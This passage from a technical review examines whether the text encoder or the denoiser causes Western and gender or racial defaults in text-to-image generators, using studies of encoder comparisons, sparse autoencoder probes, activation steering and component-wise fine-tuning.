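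Other differences between the models could easily hide an effect of the encoder. FLUX.1 schnell made its faces in 4 denoising steps and the Chinese generators in 50, and the number of steps can change how biased the output is. Wei and colleagues ran Qwen-Image with a small add-on trained to improve facial detail, which may have changed the faces in other ways too. Proteus drew 97% men and SANA 95% women, so both seem to produce a narrow range of people. Tuning a model to make attractive pictures could cause this with any encoder.

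Race is an incomplete measure of the Western default. At most 34% of Qwen-Image's faces were White, yet it is one of the five open models whose neutral pictures of homes, food and people were, on average, closest to the American ones.

### One word can change the ranking

The emotion prompts didn't mention a culture, but they changed the racial mix. Across all eight generators, the White share was 49% for the neutral prompt, 84% for surprised faces and 43% for happy ones.

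Hunyuan, the apparent exception to the White default, changed the most. It generated about 900 Asian faces out of 1,000 for the neutral prompt. For the anger prompt, FairFace classed only 197 of the 8,000 faces from all eight generators as Asian, so Hunyuan's share must have fallen from about 90% to below 20%. Its Asian default depends on the prompt's wording, which results from the neutral prompt alone would not have shown.

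A comparison of encoders needs many neutral wordings, because either the encoder or the denoiser could be responsible for the shift toward White faces that "angry" causes. The encoder may move the text vector toward White faces when the word is added, or the denoiser may have learned from training pictures in which most of the angry people are White.

### Western and Chinese developers

Wei and colleagues conclude that where a generator was developed matters much less than which generator it is. They averaged the racial mix across four Western generators and across four Chinese ones, and found a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.023 between the two averages. The average divergence between two generators in the same group was 0.306 for the Western ones and 0.464 for the Chinese ones.

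The method is biased toward that conclusion. Averaging four generators smooths out their differences, so the two averages could be close even if origin had a real effect. A second test found no difference in how far the two groups' faces departed from the makeup of the world's population, but that measure treats Hunyuan's excess of Asian faces the same as Kolors's excess of White ones. However, young White people made up 53% of the Western group's faces and 37% of the Chinese group's.

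Kolors provides better evidence than the group averages. Its developer, Kuaishou, is based in China, where about 91% of the population is Han Chinese, and the generator accepts Chinese prompts. Yet more than 80% of the faces it generated for the neutral English prompt were White.

### Changing the language of the prompt

An English prompt may make a bilingual generator draw people like those in pictures with English captions. Wei and colleagues tested this by translating the neutral prompt into Chinese and running it through the four Chinese generators with the same settings.

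White people remained over-represented. The Asian share rose slightly in Hunyuan, Qwen-Image and Wan2.1 according to the paper's supplement, and the White share rose in the same three generators according to the main text. Both could be true if the shares of Black people and Others fell, but the researchers don't reconcile the two statements. Neither is evidence that the people generated from Chinese prompts came close to matching the population of China.

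In Kolors, the prompt's language can have a large effect on a different default, gender. Women made up 46.2% of the faces for the English prompt and 0.3% for the Chinese one, although the Chinese prompt did not specify gender. Wei and colleagues suggest that the encoder represents the Chinese words for a person as male. The denoiser could equally have learned this association from pictures of men with Chinese captions.

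The results for race are ambiguous in the same way. If the share of people shown as White is the same in both languages, the encoder may be giving the two prompts nearly identical vectors, or the vectors may differ and the denoiser may produce the same share anyway. A researcher could distinguish these cases by measuring how far apart the vectors are and then checking whether the difference changes the denoiser's output.

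Urman and colleagues found that two commercial services, DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4, rewrote every prompt in English, whatever language the user had chosen. The text encoder in these services never receives the words of a Chinese prompt, so sending one tests the rewriter's translation.

*Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) tested six systems, including any prompt rewriters they had. It used 960 scenarios to score the values their pictures conveyed, such as individualism or low power distance (relative equality between, for example, parents and children). Switching from English to Chinese did not reverse the direction of any score in any system. This is consistent with the small effect of language that Wei and colleagues found, but it concerns values, and a picture can convey individualism without showing a Western place or person.

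### Languages, scripts and encoder types

In *Navigating Cultural Chasms* (2023; published in the journal TACL in 2025), Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues compared image generators across both languages and encoders. They used prompts in ten languages to generate pictures of 200 concepts, including food, weddings and cities, with six systems: Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, AltDiffusion, DeepFloyd, DALL-E, and a combination of the language model Llama 2 with Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net.

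The comparison covers two types of encoder. AltDiffusion's XLM-R and DeepFloyd's T5 were explicitly trained on several languages, while Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoders picked up other languages only from the foreign text that happened to be in their training data. Each concept was tested in five kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Example for Russian |
|---|---|
| English | "a photo of food" |
| Fully translated | "фото еда" |
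| English with the concept translated | "a photo of еда" |
| English with a nationality | "a photo of Russian food" |
| English with meaningless letters | "a photo of food йкуаскымдо" |

The last kind of prompt, a meaningless Cyrillic string, tests whether an alphabet alone can make an image look Russian, much as Struppek and colleagues tested the cultural effect of single letters. If the string makes the food look Russian, the translated prompt may have the same effect without the encoder processing the Russian word's meaning.

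To identify a picture's culture, the researchers compared its OpenCLIP vector with those of texts such as "a photo with spanish style" and asked a vision-language model for its country of origin. People rated a smaller set of pictures on cultural dimensions, such as modern versus ancient. Ventura and colleagues conclude that generators encode cultural knowledge and that the multilingual text encoder plays an important role in eliciting it.

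The design supports the first conclusion better than the second. AltDiffusion, DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion have different denoisers as well as different encoders. Using OpenCLIP to score the pictures is also questionable, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses an OpenCLIP text encoder. The pictures showed the requested concept less reliably when prompts contained more non-English text. One measure, the distance between a picture and the English text for the concept, would count these failures as cultural differences.

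These tests also measure how systems respond to a cultural signal in the prompt, such as a foreign language. Testing for the Western default requires comparing images from a plain English prompt with images from prompts that name a nationality. Ventura and colleagues' dataset, CulText2I, includes both for all six systems. A researcher could ask people whether "a photo of food" looks most like the American, Russian or Chinese version, and check whether their answers differ between encoders.

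Two newer studies cover more languages. *SoS* (2026) had native speakers translate its prompts into 13 languages, which reduces translation errors, and ran them through seven generators. It used a single seed, so each generator produced one picture per prompt, and estimating a share would require combining many prompts. *On the Limitations of Cross-Lingual Consistency in Multilingual Text-to-image Generation* (2026) introduces LingT2I, a benchmark of 33,000 prompts in ten languages. It reports unequal performance between languages and culturally influenced patterns in the output. Those patterns show that language affects the pictures, but not that the encoder causes the effect.

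### Why different encoders might share a default

Wei and colleagues consider web training data the most likely common cause, though they acknowledge that their study does not establish a mechanism. The audits of LAION support this explanation for Western generators, but nobody has audited the Chinese companies' training data in comparable depth. Hunyuan's result for the neutral prompt also shows that a developer's choices can override the influence of web data.

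A narrower version of the same explanation is that the captions were in English. If Chinese captions came with pictures of Chinese people, a Chinese prompt should produce many more Asian faces than an English one, and in these generators it did not. But a caption's language is no longer linked to place if a developer has a program caption the same pictures in both languages. AltDiffusion, which did produce an Asian face from a Chinese prompt, learned partly from captions that web authors had written in their own languages. The difference between AltDiffusion and the newer generators may therefore come from how their developers obtained the captions.

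Some generators may also have inherited a default, whatever their encoder, by training on pictures from other generators, as Gong and colleagues' model did with pictures from FLUX.1-dev. This would not fully explain the default in Kolors, where 80% of faces are White, because training on pictures from a generator like FLUX.1 schnell, where at most 35% are, would not by itself produce so high a share. Companies seldom disclose how many generated pictures they train on, so outsiders cannot check this explanation.

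The encoders may also all be biased in the same direction. Gemma-2 and ChatGLM3 were trained on large amounts of text, and both might associate "a person" with Western settings. The comparison rules out CLIP as a necessary cause, but not text encoders in general. However, an encoder trained on text alone could bias the picture only through what the denoiser learned to draw for its vectors.

Biased training data is the simplest of these explanations, and the only one for which researchers have counted the relevant pictures, at least in LAION. Comparing the eight generators cannot show whether the cause is the training data or a bias shared by the encoders, because no two generators have the same denoiser but different encoders.

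### One denoiser with several encoders

Training the same denoiser with several encoders could show whether Western defaults come from the encoder or the training data, but no published study of this kind appears to measure geographic bias. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), which introduced Google's Imagen, compared T5 with CLIP. The two performed similarly on simple captions, but on difficult prompts human judges preferred T5's images for both their quality and how well they matched the text. Wang and colleagues trained 27 generators and also tested how well the images followed the prompt. Ma and colleagues fitted four large language models to three existing generators, and their sample prompts included an origami ice dragon and a cat with a sword.

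*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trained generators to place objects in the right positions, using T5, CLIP, or an encoder that gave each token a fixed random vector. The random encoder would also be a useful control for research on the Western default, because its vectors contain no knowledge of weddings or countries. A researcher could train one generator with it and another with CLIP, on the same ordinary captioned photographs. If both drew equally Western houses for "a house", the captions and pictures would be enough to produce the default.

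Comparing two existing systems is less expensive. Ventura and colleagues combined Llama 2 with Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net, and their system can be compared with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. However, connecting Llama 2 to the U-Net took further training, which could itself have changed the default.

Researchers can compare text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 without any extra alignment. Its developers randomly switched off each of its three encoders during training, so the finished generator can work with any subset of them. A researcher could generate several hundred images of houses with T5 alone and several hundred with the two CLIP encoders alone, keeping the denoiser and the seeds the same. If the houses were noticeably more Western with CLIP, the difference would come from the encoders. If the two sets were equally Western, the denoiser could be responsible, or T5 and CLIP could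 have the same bias.

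## Finding where a known culture fails to appear

A generator that draws Western houses for "a house" may still be able to draw Nigerian ones. The simplest test is to prompt it for "a photo of a house in Nigeria". If Nigerians find the results convincing, the denoiser can draw such houses but doesn't when the prompt names no country. If the results are unconvincing, the denoiser probably saw too few captioned pictures of such houses in training.

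Passing this capability test rules out only one cause of the Western default, a denoiser that can draw nothing else. The text encoder could still cause it by placing "house" too close to "American house". It's also possible that both parts work correctly and the denoiser has accurately learned a skewed mix from training images whose captions name no place, though a developer may still want a different mix.

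To distinguish these cases, an investigator has to combine the capability test with a count of the training pictures.

| Country-tagged prompt | Neutral prompt, compared with training pictures whose captions name no place | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing | About equally Western | The denoiser learned the mix in its captions |
| Convincing | More Western | The encoder, guidance or imperfect learning added to the imbalance |
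| Not convincing | Either | Too few training pictures, or an encoder that does not convey the words |

People who know the place should judge whether an image is convincing, because a stereotype can pass an automatic test. In *Culture in Action*, Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025) found that scores for how well an image matches its text, such as CLIP's, tend to rise as the image becomes more exaggerated, whereas human ratings do not. For a prompt about an Indonesian hand game similar to rock-paper-scissors, whose name includes the word "elephant", CLIP gave a higher score to a picture with real elephants.

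### When naming the country is not enough

Naming a country usually helps, as it did in the 27-country study, but it works somewhat better for some countries than others. Malakouti and colleagues gave six recent generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX, Qwen-Image and GPT-Image-1, prompts of the form "A photorealistic photo of {activity} in {country}". The prompts covered 16 countries and activities such as weddings, funerals and meals. Language models listed the details each picture should contain, such as clothing, objects and the arrangement of people, and the researchers measured what share of those details appeared.

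This share was 4% to 8% higher for the United States and four Western European countries than for eleven countries of the Global South, and every generator showed the gap. Part of the gap may come from the lists. If the language models described Nepalese weddings less accurately than Italian ones, an accurate picture of a Nepalese wedding would match fewer of the listed details. But human raters also report failures. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), adjectives such as "Iranian" and "Brazilian" were among the words that raters most often marked as wrongly depicted, either because something specific to the country was missing or because the raters could not relate to what the picture showed.

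The clearest failures involve things that are rare in the training data. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) collected 300 foods, garments, buildings, celebrations and other cultural items from 64 countries, and tested generators with increasingly informative prompts. In its example of banku, a Ghanaian food that the paper classifies as a dumpling, the name alone produced a picture of a bank, and "banku, from Ghana" produced a man. Adding that banku is a type of dumpling produced a plausible dumpling, which a Ghanaian rater described as generic. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and Ideogram 2.0 all failed when the prompt gave only the name and the country. A jebena is a clay pot, but DALL-E 3's pictures for "jebena, from Ethiopia" did not resemble pottery.

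The picture of a bank may come from a failure in the text encoder, so this failed capability test does not necessarily show that the denoiser learned too little about Ghanaian food. "Banku" begins with "bank", and a tokenizer that splits rare words may pass that fragment to the encoder. An investigator could check by replacing the name with a description in common words, such as "a smooth ball of fermented dough served with soup". A convincing picture would show that the denoiser can draw banku and that the name caused the failure.

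Rege and colleagues also propose recognizing rare items without counting captions, by comparing the pictures for an item's name with the pictures for its category. Pictures of "pierogi" had a similarity of 0.83 to pictures of "dumpling", and pictures of "banku" 0.49. The researchers take a low similarity as a sign that the generator has not learned what kind of thing the name refers to. But a poor picture doesn't necessarily mean that the item is rare. On a scale from 0 to 1, Indian raters gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's chicken biryani only 0.31 for how likely they were to find it in their country, although biryani is a well-known dish.

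Houses and weddings are common in any large collection of captions, so total failures, as with banku, are weak evidence about the Western default for everyday nouns. A more relevant case is a generator that responds to the country's name when it is in the prompt but draws something else when it is left out.

### Probing the gap between named and unnamed cultures

In *Where Culture Fades*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the capability test on two multilingual generators, PEA-Diffusion and AltDiffusion, and then searched the generators' text encoders for the point of failure. They hypothesize that the models have learned about many cultures, but that a plain noun activates this knowledge too weakly.

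The researchers built a dataset of 7,932 samples from 15 language regions, including Arabic, Chinese, Turkish, German and Ukrainian but not English. Each sample has a real picture and two captions in the local language. One caption names the culture, as in "an Italian architecture", and the other contains only the noun and ordinary description. They used 70% of the samples for training, 20% for testing and 10% for the search inside the encoder.

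Two vision-language models classified each generated picture as one of the 15 regions or "unrecognisable", so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. PEA-Diffusion scored 35.62% when the prompt named the culture and 21.65% when it did not. AltDiffusion scored 44.39% and 23.05%.

Naming the culture therefore helped both generators, but most of their pictures still did not match it. Missing knowledge could account for some of these failures. Others may be unavoidable, because an object such as a "silver milk jug" need not look typical of any culture. The researchers do not report how often the judges identified the culture in the real test photographs from the same 16 choices, so the highest achievable score is unknown. In an easier test, which involved choosing the one of four real photographs that matched a culture, the automatic method was right 91.57% of the time and human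 experts 94.18%.

To find where the encoder handles the name of a culture, Shi and colleagues measured attention between the cultural modifier and the noun in every layer. Attention in the encoder works much as it does in the denoiser's cross-attention, except that tokens exchange information with other tokens in the prompt. For layer l, they calculated

ΔCA(l) = mean of [CA(prompt with modifier, l) − CA(noun-only prompt, l)]

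where CA is the average attention between the modifier's tokens and the noun's. A noun-only prompt has no cultural modifier, so the difference mainly reflects how strongly a layer connects the two when both are present. The value peaked at layer 16 in PEA-Diffusion and layer 14 in AltDiffusion.

The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention values in that layer. This small network represents the values as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once, and reconstructs the values from them. Shi and colleagues call the 4,096 features neurons, although they are not individual units of the original encoder. They scored each feature by multiplying how often the culture-naming prompts activated it by its average strength when active, and discarded features that also responded strongly to the noun-only prompts. A few features stood out for each culture, and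 the peaks for the six cultures they plotted did not overlap.

Finally, they switched those features off while the generators processed prompts that named the culture. PEA-Diffusion's score fell from 35.62% to 7.65%, close to what guessing would score. Switching off the same number of random features reduced it only to 33.04%. In this test, AltDiffusion's score fell from 44.54% to 12.04% with those features off, and to 42.45% with random features off.

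### Two repairs

Shi and colleagues used these findings to make the generators respond better to noun-only prompts. The first repair, which needs no training, multiplies the features for the target culture by 1 + λ (λ = 6 in the main test) and converts the result back into attention values. The second adds a small trainable module to the culture-sensitive layer and leaves the rest of the generator frozen. The researchers trained this module for 2,000 steps to make the picture generated from a noun-only prompt match the real picture from the region.

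| Prompt and change | PEA-Diffusion | AltDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Culture named, no change | 35.62% | 44.39% |
| Noun only, no change | 21.65% | 23.05% |
| Noun only, culture features amplified | 33.91% | 30.06% |
| Noun only, random features amplified | 21.04% | 20.38% |
| Noun only, trained module | 36.63% | 32.66% |
| Noun only, random version of the training | 22.34% | 21.04% |

In PEA-Diffusion, amplification closed 88% of the gap between unnamed and named cultures, and the trained module slightly exceeded the score for named cultures. In AltDiffusion, amplification closed 33% of the gap and the trained module closed 45%. Both repairs also helped with 100 captions from outside the dataset, where PEA-Diffusion's score rose from 15% to 22% with amplification and to 35% with the trained module. Fifty participants with expertise in cultural studies preferred the repaired generator to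 the others in the comparison.

The amplification result gives some support to the idea of weak activation. Multiplying a feature that is at zero leaves it at zero, so the noun-only prompts must already have activated some of the culture features slightly. The prompt's language is a likely source of that activation. But the researchers chose which culture's features to amplify, much as a user chooses which country to name. In another test, they activated the features for China, Japan, Italy, Germany or Ukraine on one neutral English prompt, and the pictures changed style accordingly. Like adding a Korean direction to an English prompt's vectors, this shows what the denoiser can draw when it is steered toward a particular culture.

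### What the masking test locates

The masking test used prompts that named a culture. In the prompt "Turkish house", the word "Turkish" can affect the picture only through the text encoder. Removing it at any point along the way will make the house look less Turkish, even if the default for plain "house" comes entirely from the denoiser's training data. The test therefore locates where the encoder carries the name of a culture, which need not be where the Western default arises. Shi and colleagues describe weak activation as a hypothesis and do not claim to have established what individual features cause.

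If masking removed only the modifier, PEA-Diffusion's score should have fallen to about 21.65%, the result for noun-only prompts, but it fell to 7.65%. The masked features may also carry the weaker cultural signal in the prompt's language, or masking them may have damaged the pictures in general. The researchers do not report image quality for this test. Random masking is a weak control for such damage because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive for any given prompt, and switching off an inactive feature does nothing. A fairer comparison would mask features that are equally active but unrelated to culture.

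The benchmark also measures something different from the Western default. It counts a picture for a noun-only Turkish prompt as correct if it looks Turkish, even if it shows the wrong object. A plain English prompt such as "a house" has no correct culture by this standard, and the score does not record whether a wrong picture looked American, Japanese or like nowhere in particular. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 25.13% on the noun-only prompts, higher than either multilingual generator, although its pictures matched the text less well as measured by CLIP. The foreign script may have given some of its pictures a local look even when the encoder did not convey the noun.

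PEA-Diffusion and AltDiffusion were trained largely to treat a translated prompt like its English original, which may also explain their failure to draw a Turkish house. That training would not explain why the English prompt produces a Western house.

A similar search could test the default directly. An investigator would look for features that distinguish "American house" from prompts naming other countries, check whether plain "house" activates them, and switch them off for the plain prompt. If the share of Western images fell, and switching off other equally active features reduced it less, the encoder would be contributing to the default. If the share did not change, the cause would more likely be in the denoiser.

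### Where the denoiser settles what the prompt leaves open

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, avoided the problem of named attributes by using prompts such as "a photo of a person". They generated many pictures, used a classifier to label each person's gender, age or race, and looked for the layers of the denoiser where the eventual label was easiest to predict. They worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but also applied the method to SDXL (which has CLIP-type encoders), SANA (which uses a language model) and FLUX.

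At each layer and denoising step, the researchers averaged the activations across the image and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict the label. The classifiers did better with activations taken just after self-attention layers than just after cross-attention layers. Self-attention layers exchange information between locations in the half-finished image and do not take the text as input. Zaleska and colleagues propose that these layers combine small cues in the starting noise, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, into one consistent person.

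To test this, they pushed each picture toward a randomly assigned group by adding a vector to the activations. They measured how far the resulting mix of groups was from an even one, so lower values mean better balance.

| Attribute | Original | Push after cross-attention | Push after self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.365 | 0.085 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.612 | 0.273 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.428 | 0.298 |

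For gender, these distances correspond to splits of about 90 to 10, 76 to 24 and 56 to 44. When fine-tuned, the self-attention layers still gave a more balanced result than the cross-attention layers for gender, but a less balanced one for age and race.

These results show where an individual picture's outcome becomes fixed, but not what sets the overall proportions. The generator uses the same text vectors for every picture of "a photo of a person", so those vectors cannot predict which pictures will show women. Suppose a generator draws 90% Western houses for "a house". The starting noise determines which pictures make up the other 10%, and self-attention may be where each picture becomes Western or non-Western. The encoder's vector could still be why the split is 90 to 10 instead of 60 to 40. A new encoder could change the split without changing where in the denoiser each picture's outcome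 becomes fixed.

Zaleska and colleagues also tested whether the denoiser's activations differ between prompts that name an attribute and prompts that leave it open. They trained classifiers to tell activations for "a photo of a man" from activations for "a photo of a person" that happened to produce a man, and did the same for seven other attributes. The classifiers were right 57% to 89% of the time on new examples, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from prompts that name a culture. However, the classifiers may only have detected the difference in wording. Vectors learned from the two types of prompt were also about equally good at balancing gender, with distances of 0.089 and 0.087.

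### Newer denoisers that also change the text vectors

The transformer layers in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX process text and image vectors together, and each can affect the other, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 keeps the text separate from the image. In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how gender and racial stereotypes arise in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

They took two prompts that differed only in the person's gender or race and ran both from the same seed. During the early part of generation, they replaced the image activations at one layer of the first run with those from the second. If the first picture came to resemble the second, that layer carried information about the attribute. The effect was strongest at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX and at layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. They infer from the attention patterns that early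 layers lay out the picture, middle layers take in the attribute from the text, and late layers spread it across the image.

This experiment has the same weakness as the masking test, which is that the prompts named the attribute. It also could not have located a bias in the text encoder because it replaced only image activations inside the denoiser.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 3 neutral prompts naming an occupation. They followed the text vectors for the occupation through the denoiser and compared them with the vectors for stereotypical and counter-stereotypical versions of the prompt. The neutral vectors moved toward the stereotypical version early on. When the researchers altered only the image activations, the text vectors moved back, which supports their explanation that the developing image influences the text. Text vectors measured inside such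 a denoiser may therefore contain a bias that was absent from the encoder's output.

Mansi and colleagues faced a related difficulty when they compared the two parts of Stable Diffusion. They recorded which cross-attention weights most affected the pictures for "nurse", "female nurse" and "male nurse", and found that the overlaps between these sets of weights matched the gender bias in the encoder's vectors. But the encoder supplies the input to the cross-attention layers, so two prompts with similar text vectors would probably depend on similar weights even if the denoiser had no bias of its own.

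The most useful evidence on the cause comes from FairImagen, a method Chen and colleagues included as a baseline. It moves the text vectors toward a version that is neutral about gender or race and leaves the denoiser unchanged. Chen and colleagues' own method pushes the image activations toward a chosen group at the layers listed above. The scores run from 0, when every picture shows the same group, to 1, when the groups are equally common.

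| Generator | Attribute | Original | Neutralized text vectors | Push inside the denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Gender | 0.084 | 0.236 | 0.600 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Race | 0.164 | 0.224 | 0.489 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Gender | 0.113 | 0.173 | 0.597 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Race | 0.176 | 0.218 | 0.656 |

With two groups, the score is twice the smaller group's share. In FLUX, that share was about 4% originally, 12% with neutralized text vectors and 30% with the push inside the denoiser. The last figure is weak evidence about the cause, because a strong enough push can balance the pictures wherever the imbalance came from. Pushing at random layers of Stable Diffusion 3 also raised the race score, to 0.506. Neutralizing the text vectors is closer to a test of the encoder, because it tries to remove a bias without adding a new one. Most of the imbalance remained after this step, which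 suggests that the denoiser caused much of it, unless the method left part of the encoder's bias in place.

The same comparison would be valuable for houses and weddings, but these studies tested mainly gender, age and race. A wedding's culture shows in the clothes, the building and the food, so the denoiser may determine it at different layers than it does a person's gender. A strong Western default also makes the method of Zaleska and colleagues harder to apply. If 95% of the houses look Western, 1,000 neutral pictures include only 50 non-Western houses for a classifier to learn from. Zaleska and colleagues had this problem with old people and added prompts such as "a person with gray hair", which brought back some of the explicit cues they had set out to avoid.

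## Fine-tuning one component at a time

Fine-tuning continues training an already trained generator on a new, much smaller set of pictures. A researcher can freeze one component while the other learns, to test whether changing only the text encoder, or only the denoiser, is enough to weaken the Western default.

### The three-arm design

The researcher makes three copies of one generator and trains them on the same culturally balanced pictures. Training updates only the text encoder in the first copy, only the denoiser in the second, and both in the third.

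The training set needs pictures from many countries, with captions that don't name the country. A photograph from Accra captioned "a house in Ghana" trains the generator on prompts that name a country. A denoiser that treats "a house in Ghana" and "a house" separately could learn from thousands of such photographs and still draw American houses for "a house".

It is difficult to train each copy equally because the denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has seven times as many parameters as the encoder. One option is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The researcher can then give the encoder and the denoiser about the same number of trainable parameters, find a good learning rate for each, and measure the Western share at several points during training.

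Retraining the denoiser's key and value matrices can have the same effect as changing the text vectors, so the denoiser-only copy is more informative if the researcher trains it twice, once with only these matrices free to change and once with them frozen. Each copy also needs a control trained on pictures with the generator's original Western share, because extra training on any pictures can change the output.

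The scoring should use nouns and wordings that were not in the training set, because a generator trained on houses and weddings might still draw American kitchens. Other words in the prompt can also introduce bias. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen) gives the example of "an assistant wearing a pink hat", where the hat may make the generator more likely to draw a woman. Prompts that name a country check for overcorrection, because "a house in the United States" should still produce an American house. Evaluators should also record how many pictures show a recognizable house.

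Several experiments described earlier each correspond to one of these copies. Struppek and colleagues and *LightFair* retrained only the encoder, Shi and colleagues trained a small module inside one encoder layer, and rinna trained both components in its second stage.

### A three-way comparison for gender

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) trained each component of Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately and then both together. They wanted to balance the numbers of men and women in pictures of occupations, so their results do not measure geographic bias.

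The method uses a classifier instead of a balanced set of pictures. The generator draws a batch of people, the classifier estimates each person's gender, and an algorithm finds the smallest set of changes that would make the batch match a target, such as half women. Training then pushes the selected faces toward their new gender. The training objective also keeps each picture similar to the one the original generator drew from the same noise.

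The error appears only in the finished picture, so training has to pass it back through about 20 denoising steps. In a simpler test, the exact calculation had made no progress after 1,000 rounds because the terms that link one step to the next grow exponentially. Training worked once the researchers dropped those terms.

The fine-tuning used 1,000 occupations, and the test used 50 others, with 60 pictures each. The imbalance in the table is the difference between the shares of men and women, averaged over the test occupations. The last column uses the image network DINO to compare each new picture with the original generated from the same noise.

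| Part trained | Gender imbalance | Similarity to the original pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | – |
| Five vectors placed before the prompt | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| U-Net (the denoiser) | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.74 |

An imbalance of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 84 to 16, and 0.23 to about 62 to 38. The encoder and the denoiser did equally well, since the 0.01 difference between them is far too small to separate from chance. Because of sampling error, even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.10 with 60 pictures per occupation, so the version with both parts trained was closer to balance than its score suggests.

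The U-Net's score may be too favourable. Training it damaged skin texture and produced some faces that the classifier assigned to one gender but people would assign to the other. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend training the text encoder or the prompt instead. Their recommendation is based on which repair does the least harm, so it would hold even if the U-Net had caused the whole imbalance.

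### Why a repair does not locate the cause

Reducing a bias by training a component doesn't show that the component caused it. The five trained vectors reduced the imbalance almost as much as retraining either network did, but they cannot have caused it because the original generator didn't have them. They worked because all the information the denoiser receives about the prompt passes through the text vectors, and a change anywhere along that route can counteract a bias from somewhere else.

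The same would be true of houses. Even if the default came entirely from the denoiser's training pictures, fine-tuning the encoder could move the vector for "a house" toward the one for "a house in Ghana" until only half of the houses looked Western. If the default came from CLIP's vectors instead, fine-tuning the denoiser could correct for it.

Some repairs need no training. *Unlocking Intrinsic Fairness in Stable Diffusion* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) showed that weaker guidance made pictures of doctors, CEOs, nurses and teachers more balanced, as did adding random noise to the text vectors during the early denoising steps. Both changes also made the pictures match the prompt less well.

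For each picture, their final method picks "female" or "male" at random, subtracts CLIP's vectors for an empty prompt from its vectors for that word, and adds the difference to the prompt's vectors. It changes only the vectors from the end-of-text marker onward, and it alternates between the changed and original vectors during denoising.

The method was tested on eight professions in which Stable Diffusion 1.5 was less balanced than its training data. The share of women rose from 8% to 37% among doctors and from 3% to 34% among CEOs, but the share of men among nurses rose only from 0.7% to 2.8%. On average, the minority gender's share was 40 percentage points away from an even split before the method was applied and 17 points away after. Gender was counted with a CLIP classifier, so the measurement is partly circular.

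The researchers conclude that a key source of the bias is that the denoising process is tied too strongly to the prompt. Their results fit other explanations equally well. Reducing the influence of the word "doctor" on the picture would weaken any association with men, whether the encoder or the denoiser learned it. Adding a random gender direction is similar to writing "male" in half of the prompts and "female" in the rest, which would balance the pictures whatever caused the bias.

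They also tested the effect of the starting noise by generating pictures of the minority gender, adding noise to them, and denoising them with a neutral prompt. The minority gender appeared more often than in ordinary output. They take this to mean that the generator can produce a fairer mix when given noise that it rarely receives. However, a picture with noise added can keep traces of the original, and those traces may have steered the denoiser.

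The study also shows why the scoring should include prompts that name a group. When the prompt asked for a man in one of the eight professions, Friedrich and colleagues' Fair Diffusion produced an almost even mix of men and women. Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned generator did not always follow the stated gender either. Similarly, a generator fine-tuned to correct Western defaults in images of houses could produce a Vietnamese house when the prompt asks for a house in Ohio.

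*BiasMap* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2025) points out that balancing the groups in a generator's output does not guarantee that the generator has separated the concepts internally. For example, a generator that draws equal numbers of male and female doctors may still associate "doctor" with "man".

### Results that would still tell the causes apart

Two repairs that fine-tune only the text encoder could have the same effect on the pictures but different effects on the encoder. Probing the encoder's embeddings before and after training would show whether a repair removed a Western lean or created a lean in the other direction.

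| Source of the default | Western share, before and after | Encoder's lean before | Encoder's lean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder | 90%, then 50% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| The denoiser | 90%, then 50% | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The probe needs the usual controls for extra words and for how common each country's name is. It also can't settle the question alone, because a denoiser may have learned to ignore a lean in its original encoder. But if fine-tuning the encoder pushes a neutral vector well past the midpoint, it is probably compensating for something outside the encoder. Shen and colleagues have released their fine-tuned weights, so anyone could now run this check for gender by measuring whether the new vector for "doctor" lies halfway between those for "male doctor" and "female doctor" or closer to the one for "female doctor".

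The opposite experiment removes the encoder's measured bias and checks the generated images. Shen and colleagues did this when they compared their own method with debiasVL, which removes biased directions from CLIP's text vectors. With debiasVL, the gender imbalance rose from 0.67 to 0.98, and the images for nearly every occupation showed only men or only women. If the measured bias had been the main cause, removing it should have reduced the imbalance. However, Mansi and colleagues, in their work on concept graphs, report that debiasVL did reduce the imbalance in four occupations. Different prompts or settings may explain the conflicting results, but one test of this kind is not enough to show whether the encoder is the main cause.

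The denoiser-only copy is most informative once it stops improving. Suppose that half of the new pictures captioned "a house" are Western, and that training the denoiser alone lowers the Western share of generated houses from 90% to 60%, after which further training doesn't lower it. If training both components lowers it to 50%, the old encoder was probably limiting the denoiser, for instance by giving "house" and "American house" vectors too similar for the denoiser to separate. The researcher should make this comparison without guidance, because guidance alone could keep the share above 50%.

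If the denoiser-only copy does reach 50%, the old encoder's vectors are compatible with a balanced mix. They may still have contributed to the original default, since the denoiser may have learned to correct for them. A successful repair shows that the frozen component does not prevent the result, but it provides less evidence about the trained component.

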